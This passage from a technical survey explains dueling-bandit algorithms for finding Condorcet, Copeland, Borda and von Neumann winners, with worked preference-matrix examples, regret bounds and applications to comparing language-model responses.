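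Their algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), keeps a running total of the evidence against each arm. For every rival that has won at least half its duels with arm i, it adds the number of duels between them times d of the observed share. Arm i remains a candidate while its total exceeds the smallest total by no more than log t plus a constant that depends on K. With the tallies above, the totals are 0 for A, 0.10 for B and about 7.4 for C and D. The cut-off is about 5.8 with the constant from the paper's experiments, so RMED also keeps A and B and drops C and D.

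The versions of RMED differ in how they choose an opponent for a candidate. RMED1 generally uses the current leader, the arm with the least evidence against it, provided that it has won most of its duels with the candidate. RMED2 estimates which opponent would add the least regret in ruling out the candidate. It usually chooses that opponent but occasionally uses the current leader in case the estimate is wrong. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a variant of RMED2 with a known number of rounds matches the lower bound on regret, including the constant factor. They expect the same of RMED2 itself but do not prove it.

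The choice of opponent mattered little on real search data. With 16 rankers, comparing each arm with the winner, instead of with the opponent that rules it out with the least regret, changed the regret by less than 1.2 percent on average. The choice matters when the winner's victories are narrow and other arms beat each other decisively. In an artificial matrix from the same paper, one arm beats three others with probability 0.6, and those three beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.9. Using the least-regret opponents there reduces the bound about ninefold. RMED2 did much better than RMED1 on that matrix, while RMED1 had less than half of RUCB's regret on all the others, including one based on 5,000 people's preferences among 16 kinds of sushi.

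### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, handles uncertainty with random draws instead of a fixed bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity, draws a value from it and acts as though that value were true. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, use two independent sets of draws in each round:

1. Count the rivals that each arm could beat according to RUCB's optimistic estimates, and keep the arms with the highest count.
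2. Draw a win probability for every pair from a Beta(wins + 1, losses + 1) distribution. The first arm is the one, among those kept, that beats the most rivals in the drawn matrix.
3. Draw new win probabilities for every arm against the first arm, with 0.5 for the first arm against itself. The second arm is the one with the highest draw, leaving out any arm that has already clearly beaten the first.
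4. Hold the duel and update the tally.

The second set of draws lets the algorithm pair an arm with itself. It must eventually pair the winner with itself to stop adding regret. Step 3 leaves out arms that have clearly beaten the first arm because another duel with them would provide little information.

With the tallies above, only A and B pass step 1. B beats C and D in nearly every drawn matrix, but A beats each of its three rivals in only 60 to 67 percent of them. So B is the first arm in about 60 percent of rounds, although A is the Condorcet winner. When B is first, its opponent is A about two-thirds of the time, and these duels gradually correct the error.

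Without step 1, the correction could take a very long time. Wu and Liu describe a matrix like the t-shirt example of Jamieson and colleagues, except that the Condorcet winner beats every other arm with probability only 0.501. The Borda winner would keep coming first in the drawn matrices. Step 1 removes the Borda winner once enough duels have shown that it loses to the Condorcet winner, although Wu and Liu, too, remark that the Borda winner may be the better choice in such a case.

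When a Condorcet winner exists, the regret grows at most as K log T + K² log log T. The proof assumes that no two arms tie, so strictly it does not cover the four-response example, in which C and D tie. In experiments with five search rankers and a Condorcet winner, Double Thompson Sampling accumulated less regret than RMED1 because it reached its long-run rate sooner.

### What the rest of the matrix is worth

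The regret bounds above describe very long runs, in which the duels spent finding a good opponent for each arm become negligible. In best-arm identification with a limited budget, that search can take up most of the duels. Saad and colleagues explicitly count the duels used in the search, for a learner that must name the Condorcet winner with error probability at most δ.

An earlier guarantee by Maiti and colleagues (2024) depends only on the winner's row of the matrix. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of duels is

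log(1/δ) × sum of 1 / (gap between the winner and arm i)² over all other arms i

One narrow victory can make this sum very large, even if other arms beat that rival easily. The method of Saad and colleagues needs at most the smaller of this sum and a second total, which counts the duels needed to find, for each inferior arm, an opponent that clearly beats it, and then to confirm that defeat to the required confidence. An opponent with a larger gap takes fewer duels to confirm but may be harder to find. If s of the K arms beat arm i by at least some gap, finding one of them takes on the order of K / (s × gap²) duels. The algorithm does not need s or the gaps as inputs.

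The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 arms, the winner beats every other arm with probability only 0.51, and each other arm loses to at least a dozen rivals with probability 0.90. With δ = 0.05, the winner's row gives about 3 million duels, while searching and confirming gives about 7,200, including roughly 5,300 for the search. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the contrast between them means much.

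The search does not help in the four-response example. B loses only to A, by a gap of 0.05, so the search would have to find A among B's opponents to show that B is not the winner. By the same formulas, this takes more comparisons than testing A against every other response. The same problem arises whenever the arms have a clear order and the winner only just beats the runner-up, because no third arm beats the runner-up.

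In each stage, the algorithm scores the remaining arms and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. An arm's score has two parts, one based on the strongest opponent found by searching all the arms, and the other on a typical bad result against the remaining arms. The second part helps when the winner is nearly tied with one rival but beats most others comfortably. The algorithm repeats the whole procedure with larger budgets until it can certify an answer.

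Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Their upper bound on the number of duels holds with probability 1 − δ, whereas Karnin (2016) bounds the average number. Karnin's bound can be smaller by a factor of up to K when δ is tiny, but it can be larger by a factor of up to K when δ is fixed and there are many arms, because the number of duels its search needs grows with the square of the number of arms.

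### When there is no Condorcet winner

In the three-response cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If we add a fourth response, E, which beats C but loses to A and B, then A and B beat two rivals each and are the Copeland winners, while C and E beat one each.

RUCB cannot settle on either winner. As the tallies grow, A drops out because C beats it, B drops out because A beats it, and C and E drop out as well. With no candidates left, RUCB draws an arm at random from all four and usually pairs it with one that beats it. This goes on indefinitely, so regret measured against the Copeland winners grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zoghi and colleagues point out that this risk matters to a search company, where every comparison is an expensive live experiment.

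Tallies can also lack a Condorcet winner when the true matrix has one. *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (Wang and You, 2026) studies this problem. In the four-response example, with 20 duels per pair, A leads all three rivals in only about 21 percent of samples, and B leads all of its rivals in about 25 percent. In the remaining 54 percent, no arm leads all the others, so a learner that names the Condorcet winner of its tallies would have no answer.

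Wang and You instead score each arm by how well two matrices fit the data, the best-fitting matrix in which that arm is the Condorcet winner and the best-fitting matrix in which some other arm is. Both always exist, so the score is defined even when the tallies form a cycle. The learner stops when the highest score passes a threshold. Wang and You leave the exact threshold open and use a heuristic one in their experiments, so the error guarantee is not yet complete. Their method also assumes that the true matrix has a Condorcet winner, and with unfamiliar options there is no way to know this at the start.

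### Two algorithms for Copeland winners

Zoghi and colleagues offer one algorithm for small pools and one for large pools. The first, Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), keeps two estimates for each pair: RUCB's optimistic estimate, which adds the bonus, and a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts it. A duel is undecided while 1/2 lies between the two estimates.

CCB counts how many rivals each arm could beat on the optimistic estimates and draws its candidate from the arms with the highest count. It then picks a challenger whose duel with the candidate is undecided, favoring arms that have clearly beaten the candidate earlier. As in RUCB, the aim is to rule out the candidate, but one defeat may not be enough. If a Copeland winner loses to L rivals, an arm is out of contention after L + 1 clear defeats. In the example with E, L is 1, so C is out once it has clearly lost to both B and E.

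CCB keeps a shortlist of L + 1 strong opponents for each arm, and does not need to settle the arm's other duels. With W winners, the bound on its regret grows as

K² + (W + L) · K · log T

divided by the square of a gap that depends on the matrix. With few winners and few losses, this has the same K log T growth as the Condorcet algorithms, plus a fixed cost of K². The fixed cost can dominate. Zoghi and colleagues cite Bing, which ran 200 experiments at a time. With 200 arms, K log T overtakes K² only when T exceeds e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷ rounds.

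The second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), turns the task into an ordinary bandit problem. To sample an arm's score, it draws a random opponent, repeats the duel until the better arm is clear, and records a one if the arm wins and a zero if it loses. The average of these records estimates the share of rivals that the arm beats, and a standard elimination method can find the arm with the highest share. SCB does this in periods of rapidly increasing length (4, 16, 256 and 65,536 rounds, and so on), and spends the rest of each period playing the arm it found against itself. Its regret grows as K log K log T, with no K² term. However, it can waste many duels on two closely matched arms when the result would not affect the winner.

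Double Thompson Sampling also works without a Condorcet winner, although its general regret bound grows as K² log T. Wu and Liu tested a refined version, which breaks ties by estimated regret, on five search rankers, three of which were Copeland winners. Its regret was less than a tenth of CCB's. The bounds therefore poorly predict which algorithm does best on a small problem.

### Ties and near-copies

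The proofs for CCB and SCB assume that no two options are exactly evenly matched. Zoghi and colleagues consider this harmless for search rankers, because systems that complex are unlikely to be indistinguishable. The assumption is less safe for language models, which often produce near-copies of the same answer.

In the three-response cycle without E, adding a second copy of C makes B the only Copeland winner. However many times the two copies duel, one half will almost always remain between the upper and lower estimates for that pair. The optimistic count therefore still allows each copy to beat both A and the other copy, which would equal B's two victories, so CCB keeps returning to the copies as candidates.

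In the four-response example, the tie between C and D is not a problem for CCB, since neither can catch up with A. But SCB may draw D as C's random opponent and keep comparing the two until the period ends, without ever getting a clear result.

Bengs and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a third answer, indifference. An arm scores one point for each rival against which a win is the most probable answer, and half a point for each rival against which indifference is. In the cycle with two copies of C, a judge who usually calls the copies equal gives B two points, each copy one and a half, and A one. A finite number of duels can establish the tie between the copies, because the learner only has to find the most common of three answers. This advantage disappears if the judge has to choose between identical responses at random.

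Their algorithm, POCOWISTA, runs challenges between arms and concentrates on those that could still be Copeland winners. Bengs and colleagues also prove that any learner may need on the order of (K² / gap²) × log(1/δ) duels, even without ties. The worst cases are matrices in which the best arm beats only about half its rivals, because the learner must then find many defeats for each other arm to rule it out. If "beats or ties" is transitive in a suitable sense, a modified version of the algorithm reduces the growth from K² to K log K.

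### Other tournament solutions

The Copeland rule is one of several that depend only on which arm beats which and ignore the margins. Social choice theorists know them as tournament solutions, and Ramamohan and colleagues brought a range of them to dueling bandits in 2016. Two well-known ones return a set of arms:

- The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat every arm outside it.
- The uncovered set leaves out any arm that another arm covers. One arm covers a second if it beats the second and also beats everything that the second beats.

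When E is added to the three-response cycle, the top cycle contains all four responses, because E beats C, C beats A, A beats B and B beats E. The uncovered set leaves out E because B beats both E and C, the only response that E beats. Only A and B are Copeland winners.

Bengs and colleagues note, citing Ramamohan and colleagues, that most tournament solutions contain all the Copeland winners. A system that needs to return one response can therefore run a Copeland algorithm and get a response that belongs to many of these sets. The larger sets are more useful when a later step, such as a safety check or a person's decision, will choose among the remaining responses. When a Condorcet winner exists, the top cycle and the uncovered set contain only that arm.

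### Language models as arms and judges

When the arms are whole language models, the cheapest opponent in duels may not be the cheapest in money. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* derives a lower bound on the total expense of finding the Condorcet winner. For each inferior model m it takes the opponent n with the smallest value of

(cost of m + cost of n) / d(P(m, n))

considering only opponents that beat m. The bound adds these values together and multiplies the sum by log(1/(4δ)). Suppose that a model with a cost of one per response loses to two others. One of them beats it at 0.80 and costs nine, and the other beats it at 0.70 and costs one. The cheap opponent needs more than twice as many duels to expose the model but does so for less than half the money.

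The best allocation of spending needs only one pair for each inferior model. The paper's algorithm estimates that allocation as it runs and gives every pair a minimum number of duels in case an early estimate is wrong. Its cost approaches the lower bound as the tolerated error shrinks. The algorithm assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. All the language-model datasets the paper examined had one, though some had cycles among the lower-ranked models.

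When human or model judgments become training data, the choice of pairs determines what the dataset contains. Most dueling bandit algorithms react to each noisy result, so two runs on the same preferences can soon compare quite different responses. Deb and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two runs choose the same pair in every round when they share internal random numbers but receive independent judgments. Their algorithms round the estimated scores to a randomly placed grid that both runs share, so small differences between the two runs' estimates usually disappear.

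This consistency increases the regret bound, which contains the factor K²/ρ² under strong stochastic transitivity and K⁴/ρ² under the relaxed version. Requiring agreement in 99 percent of cases instead of 90 percent multiplies the bound by a hundred. In experiments with synthetic and language-model preferences, repeated runs of ordinary algorithms diverged early. The replicable algorithms produced identical sequences of pairs at close to the target rate and still settled on the best arm.

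## Finding Borda winners

A Borda winner always exists, and a learner can look for it with almost any algorithm for ordinary bandits. The number of duels needed depends on the gaps between the arms' average win rates, which can be much larger or much smaller than the gaps in individual duels. Keeping regret low during the search is harder, because the learner has to keep playing weak arms to measure the strong ones.

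### The Borda reduction

An ordinary bandit algorithm needs a numerical payoff for each arm it tries. A duel can provide one if the learner picks the opponent uniformly at random from the other K − 1 arms and records a one for a win and a zero for a loss. An arm's Borda score is its chance of winning such a duel, so each recorded result is an unbiased estimate of the score. Jamieson and colleagues call this the Borda reduction and trace it to *Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits* (Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues, 2013). In the four-response example, the learner can estimate B's score of 0.75 without estimating any individual entry of the matrix.

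If b is the Borda winner, the number of duels needed to find it with error probability at most δ is roughly

log(1/δ) × sum of 1 / (Borda(b) − Borda(i))² over all other arms i

This leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. If every gap is at least some fixed size, the total grows in proportion to K. Jamieson and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for matrices whose entries all lie between 3/8 and 5/8, so without further assumptions no algorithm can improve much on the reduction.

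*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) uses successive elimination. In each round, every remaining arm duels a random opponent, and an arm drops out once its average is clearly below the leader's. Opponents still come from the full pool, including the arms that have dropped out. Otherwise, A would overtake B in the four-response example once C and D had dropped out.

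Heckel and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model hardly helps with this task. As long as no duel's outcome is close to certain, knowing that the model holds reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. The reduction can be larger when some probabilities are very close to zero or one.

### When averages are easier to separate than pairs

Hoeffding's inequality provides a way to compare the number of duels needed to find a Condorcet winner and a Borda winner. If an arm wins each of n independent duels with probability p, the chance that its observed share of wins falls short of p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

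In the four-response example, A beats B with probability 0.55. The learner needs about 600 duels to show that this probability is above 0.50 with a 5 percent chance of error, because e^(−2n × 0.05²) must be at most 0.05 after n duels. The Borda scores of B and A are 0.75 and 0.55. If each arm has n duels against random opponents, the chance that their averages come out in the wrong order is at most e^(−n × 0.20²), so 75 duels per arm, or 150 in all, are enough.

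The gap is four times as large, which alone would divide the number of duels by sixteen. But the Borda comparison is between two unknown averages instead of one unknown and a fixed threshold, which multiplies the number by four.

The same calculation gives the cost of naming a winner among all four responses, with the 5 percent divided equally among the three comparisons:

| Task | Duels |
|---|---|
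| Name the Borda winner, B | about 240 |
| Name the Condorcet winner, A, if one is known to exist | about 850 |
| Show that A beats every other response | about 2,460 |

The figure in the second row is lower than the one in the third because duels with B quickly rule out C and D. All three figures are for duels planned by someone who knows the gaps, so a real algorithm would need more duels.

The comparison can also go the other way. Suppose A's probability of beating each of the others rises to 0.71, while the probabilities for duels among B, C and D stay the same.

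| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.710 |
| B | 0.29 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.697 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0.297 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | 0.297 |

A is now both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Showing that it beats B takes 34 duels, but showing that it has the higher Borda score takes about 33,700 duels against random opponents. If the 0.71 were 0.70, the two Borda scores would be equal, and no number of duels could show that A's was higher.

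A learner can use far fewer duels if it accepts an arm that is nearly the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe this relaxed goal, which is to return, with high probability, an arm within some tolerance ε of the winner. With a tolerance of 0.02, either A or B would do in the matrix above. Choosing B sacrifices almost no Borda score, even though B loses 71 percent of its duels with A.

### When a few opponents tell the arms apart

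Choosing opponents at random wastes duels if the leading arms are equally likely to beat most of them. Suppose there are 100 arms and the best two, F and G, tie with each other. G beats each of the other 98 arms with probability 0.75. F does too, except that it beats one of them, X, with probability 0.95. F is the Borda winner, but its Borda score is only 0.20/99, or about 0.002, higher than G's, and by Hoeffding's inequality the reduction needs about 1.5 million duels to separate them.

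Duels against X alone would take 150. The learner doesn't know which arm is X, but even 75 duels for each of F and G against all 98 candidates come to only 14,700. (The true number is somewhat higher, because among 98 candidates a few will show large differences by chance.)

Jamieson and colleagues compare a matrix of this kind with one that has essentially the same Borda gaps, but where the difference between the top two arms is spread thinly over all their opponents. A learner that knows each matrix but not which arm is which needs on the order of K log K duels for the first and at least K² for the second. The Borda scores alone therefore don't determine how hard the problem is for a learner that knows something about the structure.

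Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), looks for informative opponents as it goes. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw one opponent at random from the full pool and have it duel every remaining arm.
2. Drop any arm whose average is clearly below another's, as in ordinary successive elimination.
3. For each pair of remaining arms, find the k opponents against which their observed results differ most. Add up those differences, along with twice the gap in the pair's own duel, and drop the arm that the total clearly counts against.

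The third part assumes that the k largest differences favour the true winner and that the differences against any other k opponents add up to at most a third of that lead. If G did better than F by 0.003 against each of the 97 ordinary arms, G would be the Borda winner, since 97 × 0.003 is more than 0.20. A learner that looked only at X would then pick the wrong arm.

If the assumption holds, the number of duels needed to eliminate a close rival can fall to about (k + 1)²/K of the usual number. On simulated matrices with 10 to 80 arms, in which one opponent separated the top two, the number of duels grew roughly in proportion to K for SECS and to K² for the plain reduction.

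The gains on real rankings were smaller. Jamieson and colleagues used two Microsoft web-search datasets, with 136 and 46 single-feature rankers. In each duel they drew two documents, and the ranker that agreed with human relevance labels won. If the rankers agreed with each other, they picked the winner by coin toss. With small values of k, SECS needed as few as half as many duels as the plain reduction. It never returned the wrong arm, although the experiments used a much looser elimination threshold than the proof requires.

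Before testing on the larger dataset, the researchers removed one ranker whose Borda score was very close to the winner's and whose results followed a different pattern from the others', so the tests leave out the kind of rival for which the choice of opponents matters most. They recommend k = 5 for typical problems. With 46 rankers, the factor (k + 1)²/K is then 36/46, so the theory predicts little saving. The smaller dataset also has a Condorcet winner, which comes second by Borda score.

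### Why regret is harder than identification

Random opponents become costly when the learner has to minimize regret, because both arms in a duel count. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, define the Borda regret of a round between i and j as

Borda(b) − (Borda(i) + Borda(j)) / 2

In the four-response example, a duel between B and a random opponent adds 0.10 to regret if the opponent is A and 0.20 if it is C or D, or about 0.17 on average. A learner that always played B as its first arm and drew the second at random would still accumulate regret of about 167,000 over a million rounds. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, point out that an ordinary bandit algorithm would have regret on the order of √T if only the first arm counted. When both arms count, its regret under the Borda reduction grows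 in proportion to T.

The learner must therefore eventually stop drawing random opponents and play its chosen arm against itself. If it explores for n rounds, the exploration adds regret in proportion to n. Its estimates of the K scores are then off by about √(K/n), so the arm it chooses may add that much regret in each remaining round, or about T√(K/n) in total. The two sources of regret are equal when n is about K^(1/3) T^(2/3), and the total regret is then of the same order. With four arms and a million rounds, this is about 15,900, compared with 2,000 for √(KT), the corresponding rate for ordinary bandits. Both figures omit constants.

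The result depends on counting regret for both arms. Weak regret counts only the better arm, so a random opponent adds no regret when the other arm is the winner. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) proves a bound on the order of √(KT log K) for weak regret with a Borda winner, even when preferences change.

### The lower bound

Saha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in general. In their proof, they divide the arms into two equal groups, one good and one bad. Two arms from the same group are equally likely to beat each other, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9. The good arms then have Borda scores of about 0.7 and the bad arms about 0.3. The learner has to find the one good arm that beats the bad arms with probability 0.9 + ε instead.

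Duels between good arms provide no information, because they are ties whichever arm is special. The learner can find the special arm only by playing good arms against bad ones, and each of these duels adds about 0.2 in regret. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels for each good arm, so the search costs about K/ε². A learner that gives up the search will probably settle on the wrong good arm and lose an amount proportional to ε in every round, or εT in total. Its regret is therefore at least on the order of

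min(εT, K/ε²)

For a given T, the hardest choice of ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), which makes both terms equal to K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

An ordinary bandit algorithm avoids this problem by discarding bad arms, after which exploration adds less regret. Here the bad arms are the only source of information, so exploration adds as much regret at the end of the search as at the beginning. Finding an arm that beats or ties all the others would be easier, because every good arm qualifies.

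The T^(2/3) rate arises even when the preference matrix never changes, but it depends on letting the gap between the best Borda score and the rest shrink as the run gets longer. For a fixed gap Δ, Saha and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of about K log T / Δ² and a lower bound of K/Δ². The usual rate for ordinary bandits has Δ in place of Δ², and the extra factor of 1/Δ is the penalty for having to play bad arms.

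### Preferences that change

In the adversarial setting, the preference matrix can change every round, and the sequence of matrices may be the worst possible for the learner's algorithm. The learner competes with the arm that has the highest total Borda score over all rounds. A Condorcet winner is a less natural target here because the usual definition requires one arm to beat all the others in every round.

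The algorithm of Saha and colleagues, Dueling-EXP3, draws both arms independently from the same distribution q, which favours arms that have done well. Likely opponents would count too much in a simple average of the results, so the algorithm reweights them. If i wins a duel against j, the estimate of i's score for that round is

1 / (K · q(i) · q(j))

and otherwise it is zero. A pair that comes up half as often gets twice the weight, so on average every opponent counts equally. The algorithm then raises the probability of arms with high total estimates, while keeping a small minimum probability for every arm so that no weight becomes too large. Its regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound up to a constant and a small logarithmic factor.

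In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, Suk and Agarwal (2024) take on the harder problem of tracking a Borda winner that changes during the run. Their algorithm's regret is about L^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where L is the number of stretches between the changes that matter, and the algorithm doesn't need to know L. The analysis uses a weighted Borda score, in which opponents can be drawn from any distribution over the arms. Equal weights give the usual Borda score. Putting all the weight on the Condorcet winner gives Condorcet regret, but this is harder to use because the learner doesn't know which arm that is.

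### Using features of the arms

With many arms, even K^(1/3) can be a large factor. Wu and colleagues reduce it by assuming that the learner knows d features for each pair of arms, and that a weighted sum of those features determines the probability of winning. The unknown weights are the same for every pair, so a duel between two arms also provides information about the others. Because the features describe pairs of arms, the model still allows cycles.

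The main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, BETC-GLM, duels a set of pairs chosen to estimate the weights efficiently, then fits the weights and uses them to compute every arm's Borda score. It plays the arm with the highest score against itself for the rest of the run. Its regret is about d^(2/3) T^(2/3) for any number of arms K, or (d log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) when K is not too large. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of d^(2/3) T^(2/3), using a matrix much like that of Saha and colleagues but with 2^(d+1) arms. Features therefore make regret depend less on the number of arms, but it still grows as T^(2/3).

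Regret grows only as √T if the features of a pair are the difference between its two arms' features and the probability that one arm beats the other is the logistic function of the weighted sum of those features. This is a Bradley–Terry model, so the same arm wins under every definition of a winner, and the learner can compare good arms directly.

In simulations with a million rounds, BETC-GLM had lower regret than algorithms that ignore the features, both on the hard matrix with 128 arms and in a test based on crowdworkers' comparisons of 100 historical events. For the second test, however, Wu and colleagues fitted their own kind of model to the crowdworkers' answers and drew the duels from it. The test therefore shows that features help when the model is right, but not how well the model describes people's answers.

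### One algorithm for fixed and changing preferences

A learner may not know whether preferences will stay fixed. For each definition, Akash and colleagues give one algorithm that works in either case. They study a more general problem in which the learner shows m options at once and sees only the winner. In their model, the winner is determined as if two of the m options were picked at random to duel.

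Both algorithms fill the m places with copies of two arms, a method from Gajane's *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024). Duels between copies of the same arm pull the observed win rate towards one half. With four places, for example, a win probability of 0.90 becomes about 0.77. A simple formula corrects this, and the win rate's distance from one half never shrinks to less than half its original size, so any algorithm for pairs will work.

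For Condorcet winners, MetaDueling passes these results to an existing algorithm, Versatile-DB. For Borda winners, SA-MiDEX starts by dueling every pair in turn to measure the whole matrix. It then runs successive elimination with random opponents and checks whether each pair's results still agree with the first measurements. If the results drift too far from those measurements, it switches permanently to a method like Dueling-EXP3.

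The table gives the regret bounds without constants. Δ is an arm's gap to the Condorcet winner in the Condorcet column and its gap in Borda score in the Borda column. The sums are over the inferior arms.

| | Condorcet | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, guarantee | sum of log T / Δ | K² log(KT) + K log² T + sum of K log(KT) / Δ² |
| Fixed preferences, lower bound | sum of log T / Δ | sum of log T / Δ |
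| Changing preferences, guarantee | √(KT) | K√(T log(KT)) + (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Changing preferences, lower bound | √(KT) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

The Condorcet guarantees match their lower bounds but, unlike the Borda guarantees, they assume that one arm beats or ties all the others in every round, even when preferences change.

For fixed preferences, the Borda guarantee is well above the lower bound in the table, partly because that bound is not always the highest one known. In the matrices of Saha and colleagues, the other good arms trail the best by only a small gap Δ, and the learner has to play much worse arms to tell the good ones apart, which forces a regret of about K/Δ². On those matrices the sum in the guarantee is about K² log(KT) / Δ², so SA-MiDEX's regret may still be larger than that of their fixed-gap algorithm by a factor of K. For changing preferences, the T^(2/3) term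 becomes the larger one only after about K⁴ rounds, which is 100 million for 100 arms.

Measuring every pair at the start also takes many rounds. By Akash and colleagues' formula, this first phase would take about 2,800 rounds of a million-round run with 4 arms. With 64 arms, it would need more than the full million.

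## Finding von Neumann winners

A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the arms, so a learner has to find a set of probabilities instead of a single arm. Calculating these probabilities is routine when the preference matrix is known, and when it isn't, two bandit algorithms can find them by playing against each other.

### The preference matrix as a game

Let G(i, j) = P(i, j) − 1/2. Suppose two players each pick an arm in secret. If one picks i and the other picks j, the first gains G(i, j) and the second loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same arms and G(j, i) = −G(i, j).

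If the players pick single arms, it matters who commits first. In the three-response cycle (A beats B at 0.90, B beats C at 0.60, C beats A at 0.60), a player who names a response first loses at least 60 percent of the time to a well-chosen reply. According to von Neumann's minimax theorem, the disadvantage disappears if players commit to probabilities instead:

max over p of min over q of G(p, q) = min over q of max over p of G(p, q)

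Here G(p, q) is the first player's average gain when the players use mixtures p and q. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee if it announces p first, and the right side is the most it can guarantee if the opponent announces q first. The right side is at least zero because the first player can copy q and break even. The left side is at most zero because the opponent can copy p. Since the two sides are equal, both are zero. A mixture p that achieves the left side therefore at least breaks even against every arm, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

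A linear program computes it from a known matrix:

maximize v, subject to
- sum of p(i) · G(i, j) over all i ≥ v, for every arm j
- sum of p(i) over all i = 1, and every p(i) ≥ 0

The best v is always zero, which gives a quick check on the answer. For the three-response cycle, the program returns weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same ones already found by balancing gains and losses.

### Sparring

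When the matrix is unknown, a learner can run two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, call this method Sparring. Each round has three steps:

1. The left and right algorithms each pick an arm, without seeing the other's choice.
2. The two arms duel.
3. The algorithm whose arm won receives a payoff of one, the other receives zero, and both update.

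Ailon and colleagues assumed that each arm has a hidden utility, so that one arm is best. Even then, they could not prove a regret bound for Sparring, because the left algorithm's payoff from an arm depends on the right algorithm's changing choices, and vice versa. The two might keep each other stuck on poor choices. Another of their methods, Doubler, avoids this by keeping one side's mixture fixed for periods of doubling length, which can increase the regret by a factor of log T. Sparring still had the lowest regret of five algorithms in all 16 of their tests. Each test had six arms and a clear best one, so none involved a cycle.

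The difficulty goes away with bandit algorithms built for adversarial payoffs, whose guarantees hold however the payoffs change. Such an algorithm has small regret compared with the best fixed arm, meaning the arm that would have earned most against the same sequence of opponents. Let r be the left algorithm's regret per round and s the right's. Then:

- Some arm wins at least half its duels against the right side's average mixture. A copy of that mixture would tie with it, so at least one arm in the copy must do no worse than tie.
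- The left algorithm therefore won at least 1/2 − r of its duels, and the right at most 1/2 + r.
- No fixed arm would have won more than 1/2 + r + s against the left side's choices, since the right algorithm came within s of the best one.

As r and s shrink, the left side's average mixture approaches a von Neumann winner, and by the same argument so does the right side's. With standard algorithms, r and s shrink at about √(K/T), so total regret grows as √(KT). This is slower than the worst-case T^(2/3) growth of Borda regret, because sparring does not need to keep playing weak arms.

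### Why the average converges and the current strategy may not

The three-response cycle shows why the guarantee concerns average play. Suppose both sides know the win probabilities and start with A. Each side then plays whichever response would have done best against the other's choices so far, keeping its current response if there is a tie. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. Because both sides start with A and follow the same rule, they always play the same response.

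| Rounds | Response played | Share of A so far | Share of B so far | Share of C so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2–7 | C | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| 8–10 | B | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 11–19 | A | 53% | 16% | 32% |
| 20–61 | C | 16% | 5% | 79% |
| 62–73 | B | 14% | 21% | 66% |
| 74–91 | A | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| 92–169 | C | 17% | 9% | 75% |
| 170–190 | B | 15% | 19% | 66% |

A run of A makes C the best reply, a run of C makes B the best reply, and a run of B makes A the best reply again. After the opening round, each run of C is 36 rounds longer than the previous run of C, while runs of A and B each grow by nine rounds. The totals for A, B and C therefore approach the ratio 1:1:4, which is the von Neumann winner. After 100 cycles, or about 268,000 rounds, their shares are 16.6, 16.7 and 66.7 percent. But in the last 894 rounds both sides played only B, and anyone who replied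 with A would have won 90 percent of those duels.

Adversarial bandit algorithms randomize and change strategy more gradually, but their current mixtures can cycle in the same way. To play the equilibrium, a system has to keep a record of the whole run. It can then pick a past round at random and play the arm from that round. Keeping only the latest strategy is simpler, and the question of when that is safe also arises in self-play training methods.

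Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, prove that the current mixtures converge if there is a single pure equilibrium, which in a dueling bandit means a Condorcet winner. Both sides must use Tsallis-INF, an algorithm designed for both fixed and adversarial payoffs. The distance from equilibrium then shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. For games in general, they cite an earlier method whose bound shrinks only as 1/t^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many.

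### Contexts and policies

Dudík and colleagues added contexts, such as user descriptions, to dueling bandits. Their learner chooses from a given set of policies, which are rules that map each context to an arm. The set might be all decision trees of a certain size.

Each policy can be treated as an arm in a much larger matrix. The entry for policies π and ρ is the probability that the arm π picks beats the arm ρ picks, averaged over contexts. This matrix also describes a symmetric game, so it has a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over policies. Duplicate policies leave this winner unchanged, which is useful because a set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

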